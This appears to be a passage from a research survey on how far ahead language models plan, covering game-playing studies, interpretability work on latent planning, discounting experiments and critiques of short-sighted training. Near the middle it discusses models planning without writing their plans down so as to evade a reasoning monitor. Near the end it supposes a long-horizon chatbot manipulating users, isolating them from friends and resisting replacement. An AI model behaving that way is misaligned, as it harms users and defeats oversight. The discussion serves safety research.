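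A γ near zero here is compatible with taking the rest of the game into account, because the formula scores the position right after a move by features such as unblocked rows of three pieces, which matter because of what can happen next. The models were therefore closer to greedy on value than greedy on reward. The study covers only one game, and its analysis leaves out GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which played in the tournament but whose reasoning is available only in summary.

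*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model trained to choose single moves in noughts and crosses. The model still wrote out a plan several moves long. It chose the best move but described the board incorrectly, so the plan may have had little to do with its choice.

### Games that may end at any moment

Some models adjust their behaviour when told how long an interaction is likely to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered several models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. The prompt included this probability and an instruction to maximise total score.

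A constant chance of ending works like a discount factor, so the three versions have γ = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − γ) on average, and always defecting earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is better when γ is above 0.5. With a 25% chance of ending, cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8, while with a 75% chance, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

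| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour matches the calculation. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from it. The tournament replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers, so in the 75% version Gemini went from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and no copies of GPT-4o mini were left.

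The models' written explanations differed too. In a sample from the 75% version, Gemini referred to the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini in three of ten. Among older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63.1% to 47.3% when the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's barely changed (80.9% to 80.2%).

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models, so the exact rates may not be reliable. But the difference at 75% is too large to dismiss. It also shows that short horizons can reduce cooperation. A player that expects more rounds has a selfish reason to keep its partner's trust, and Gemini largely stopped cooperating when that reason disappeared.

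### Preparing for words not yet written

Language models can also plan within a reply without writing the plan down. The best-known example is a rhyme by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Lindsey and colleagues found internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model began the second line. Changing these representations changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

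Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a language model plans. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. That representation must also cause the model to choose words in between that lead naturally to the later word, which they call backward planning. Being able to read a future word from the model's internal state isn't enough, because the model may not use that information.

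Researchers tested whether language models plan ahead by using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before "accountant". The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them where models had failed made correct answers more likely.

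The evidence for longer-range planning is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models writing rhyming couplets often had the rhyme ready in advance, but even the larger models didn't shape the rest of the line to fit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning for rhymes and answers in 23 open models, some with only one billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line, and that this pattern appears as models get larger.

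Language models seem to look only a short way ahead internally when a problem requires several steps of calculation. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal state while it was still reasoning. One task was to determine whether a digit appeared an even or an odd number of times. The predictions were about 50% accurate, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then accuracy rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the internal state sometimes gave a rough indication of the answer from the start.

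All of this planning takes place within a reply, so it is compatible with goals that end when the reply does, but it makes a model's plans harder to oversee. Hanna and Ameisen warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Given the four-in-a-row results, a monitor could also mistake a written plan for one the model is acting on.

### How models weigh sooner against later

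A model that can look far ahead may still give distant outcomes little weight. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire, which offers a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later, to compare the hyperbolic discount rates (κ) of people and language models. People had a κ of about 0.013 per day, so a reward loses half its value when delayed by about 77 days. The language models had a κ below 0.005 per day, so the same loss takes a delay of more than 200 days.

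These preferences weren't stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with four billion parameters less patient and one with eight billion more patient.

Another test checked whether 30 models could respect a deadline. The choice was between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for someone who needed the result within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. The Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95% of the time, though the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that stopped working at longer deadlines. Stronger models have largely overcome the difficulty with deadlines, so results from small models shouldn't be applied to them without checking.

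Developers may be able to adjust such preferences directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same kind of adjustment to questions about whether a user should take money now or wait, a task that wasn't used to find the pattern.

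But the model doesn't receive the money in any of these tests. Advising a user to wait may reflect the financial advice in its training text, and doesn't show how far ahead the model's own goals extend, if it has any.

### The complaint that training is too short-sighted

Safety researchers have looked to short horizons as a protection, but Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, regard them as a source of harm. Their concern is that developers train chatbots on what users like at the moment, although people now use these systems for months or years. They describe four areas in which an immediate benefit can come with a long-term cost:

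| Area | Immediate benefit | Possible long-term cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and learning | Less effort, faster work | Weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Relationships | Company, practice for hard conversations | Weaker social skills, withdrawal from other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, less resilience in real conflicts |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, freedom to explore | Less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose at work |

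Evidence for these harms includes a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Other research found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. Denton and colleagues don't blame training alone, and they acknowledge that some long-term effects are good. For example, people with moderate social networks may become less lonely by using an AI companion.

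One proposal is for developers to take account of effects that unfold over many conversations, from days to years. This would require long-term studies of users, ways to turn the findings into training objectives, and decisions about whose welfare counts and when to override what a user wants now. Its proponents warn against using continued engagement as the measure. Recommender systems made a similar move toward longer-term effects when they went from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, but users may also come back because they are addicted.

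The way developers lengthen a model's horizon can make it less safe. Suppose they reward a chatbot for how well its users say they are doing after six months. Good advice would raise the score, but so would persuading users to describe their lives more cheerfully, or turning them against friends who think they should stop using it. Such influence might take dozens of conversations to work, so a chatbot rewarded for one reply at a time would gain nothing from the later effects, while the six-month reward would include them. The chatbot with the six-month reward would also have a reason to avoid being replaced before users are surveyed if its replacement might lower the score.

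Researchers could study which kinds of reply leave people worse off later. Developers could then have the people or models that score replies consider the findings, without giving the chatbot a six-month reward. As in MONA, the score would depend only on the scorer's forecast at the time of the reply, so the chatbot would gain nothing from steering users over later conversations, though it could still gain by misleading the scorer. Scorers would also have to weigh the forecast against the user's request, since a student who asks for a finished essay tonight may learn more from a writing lesson but has not asked for one.
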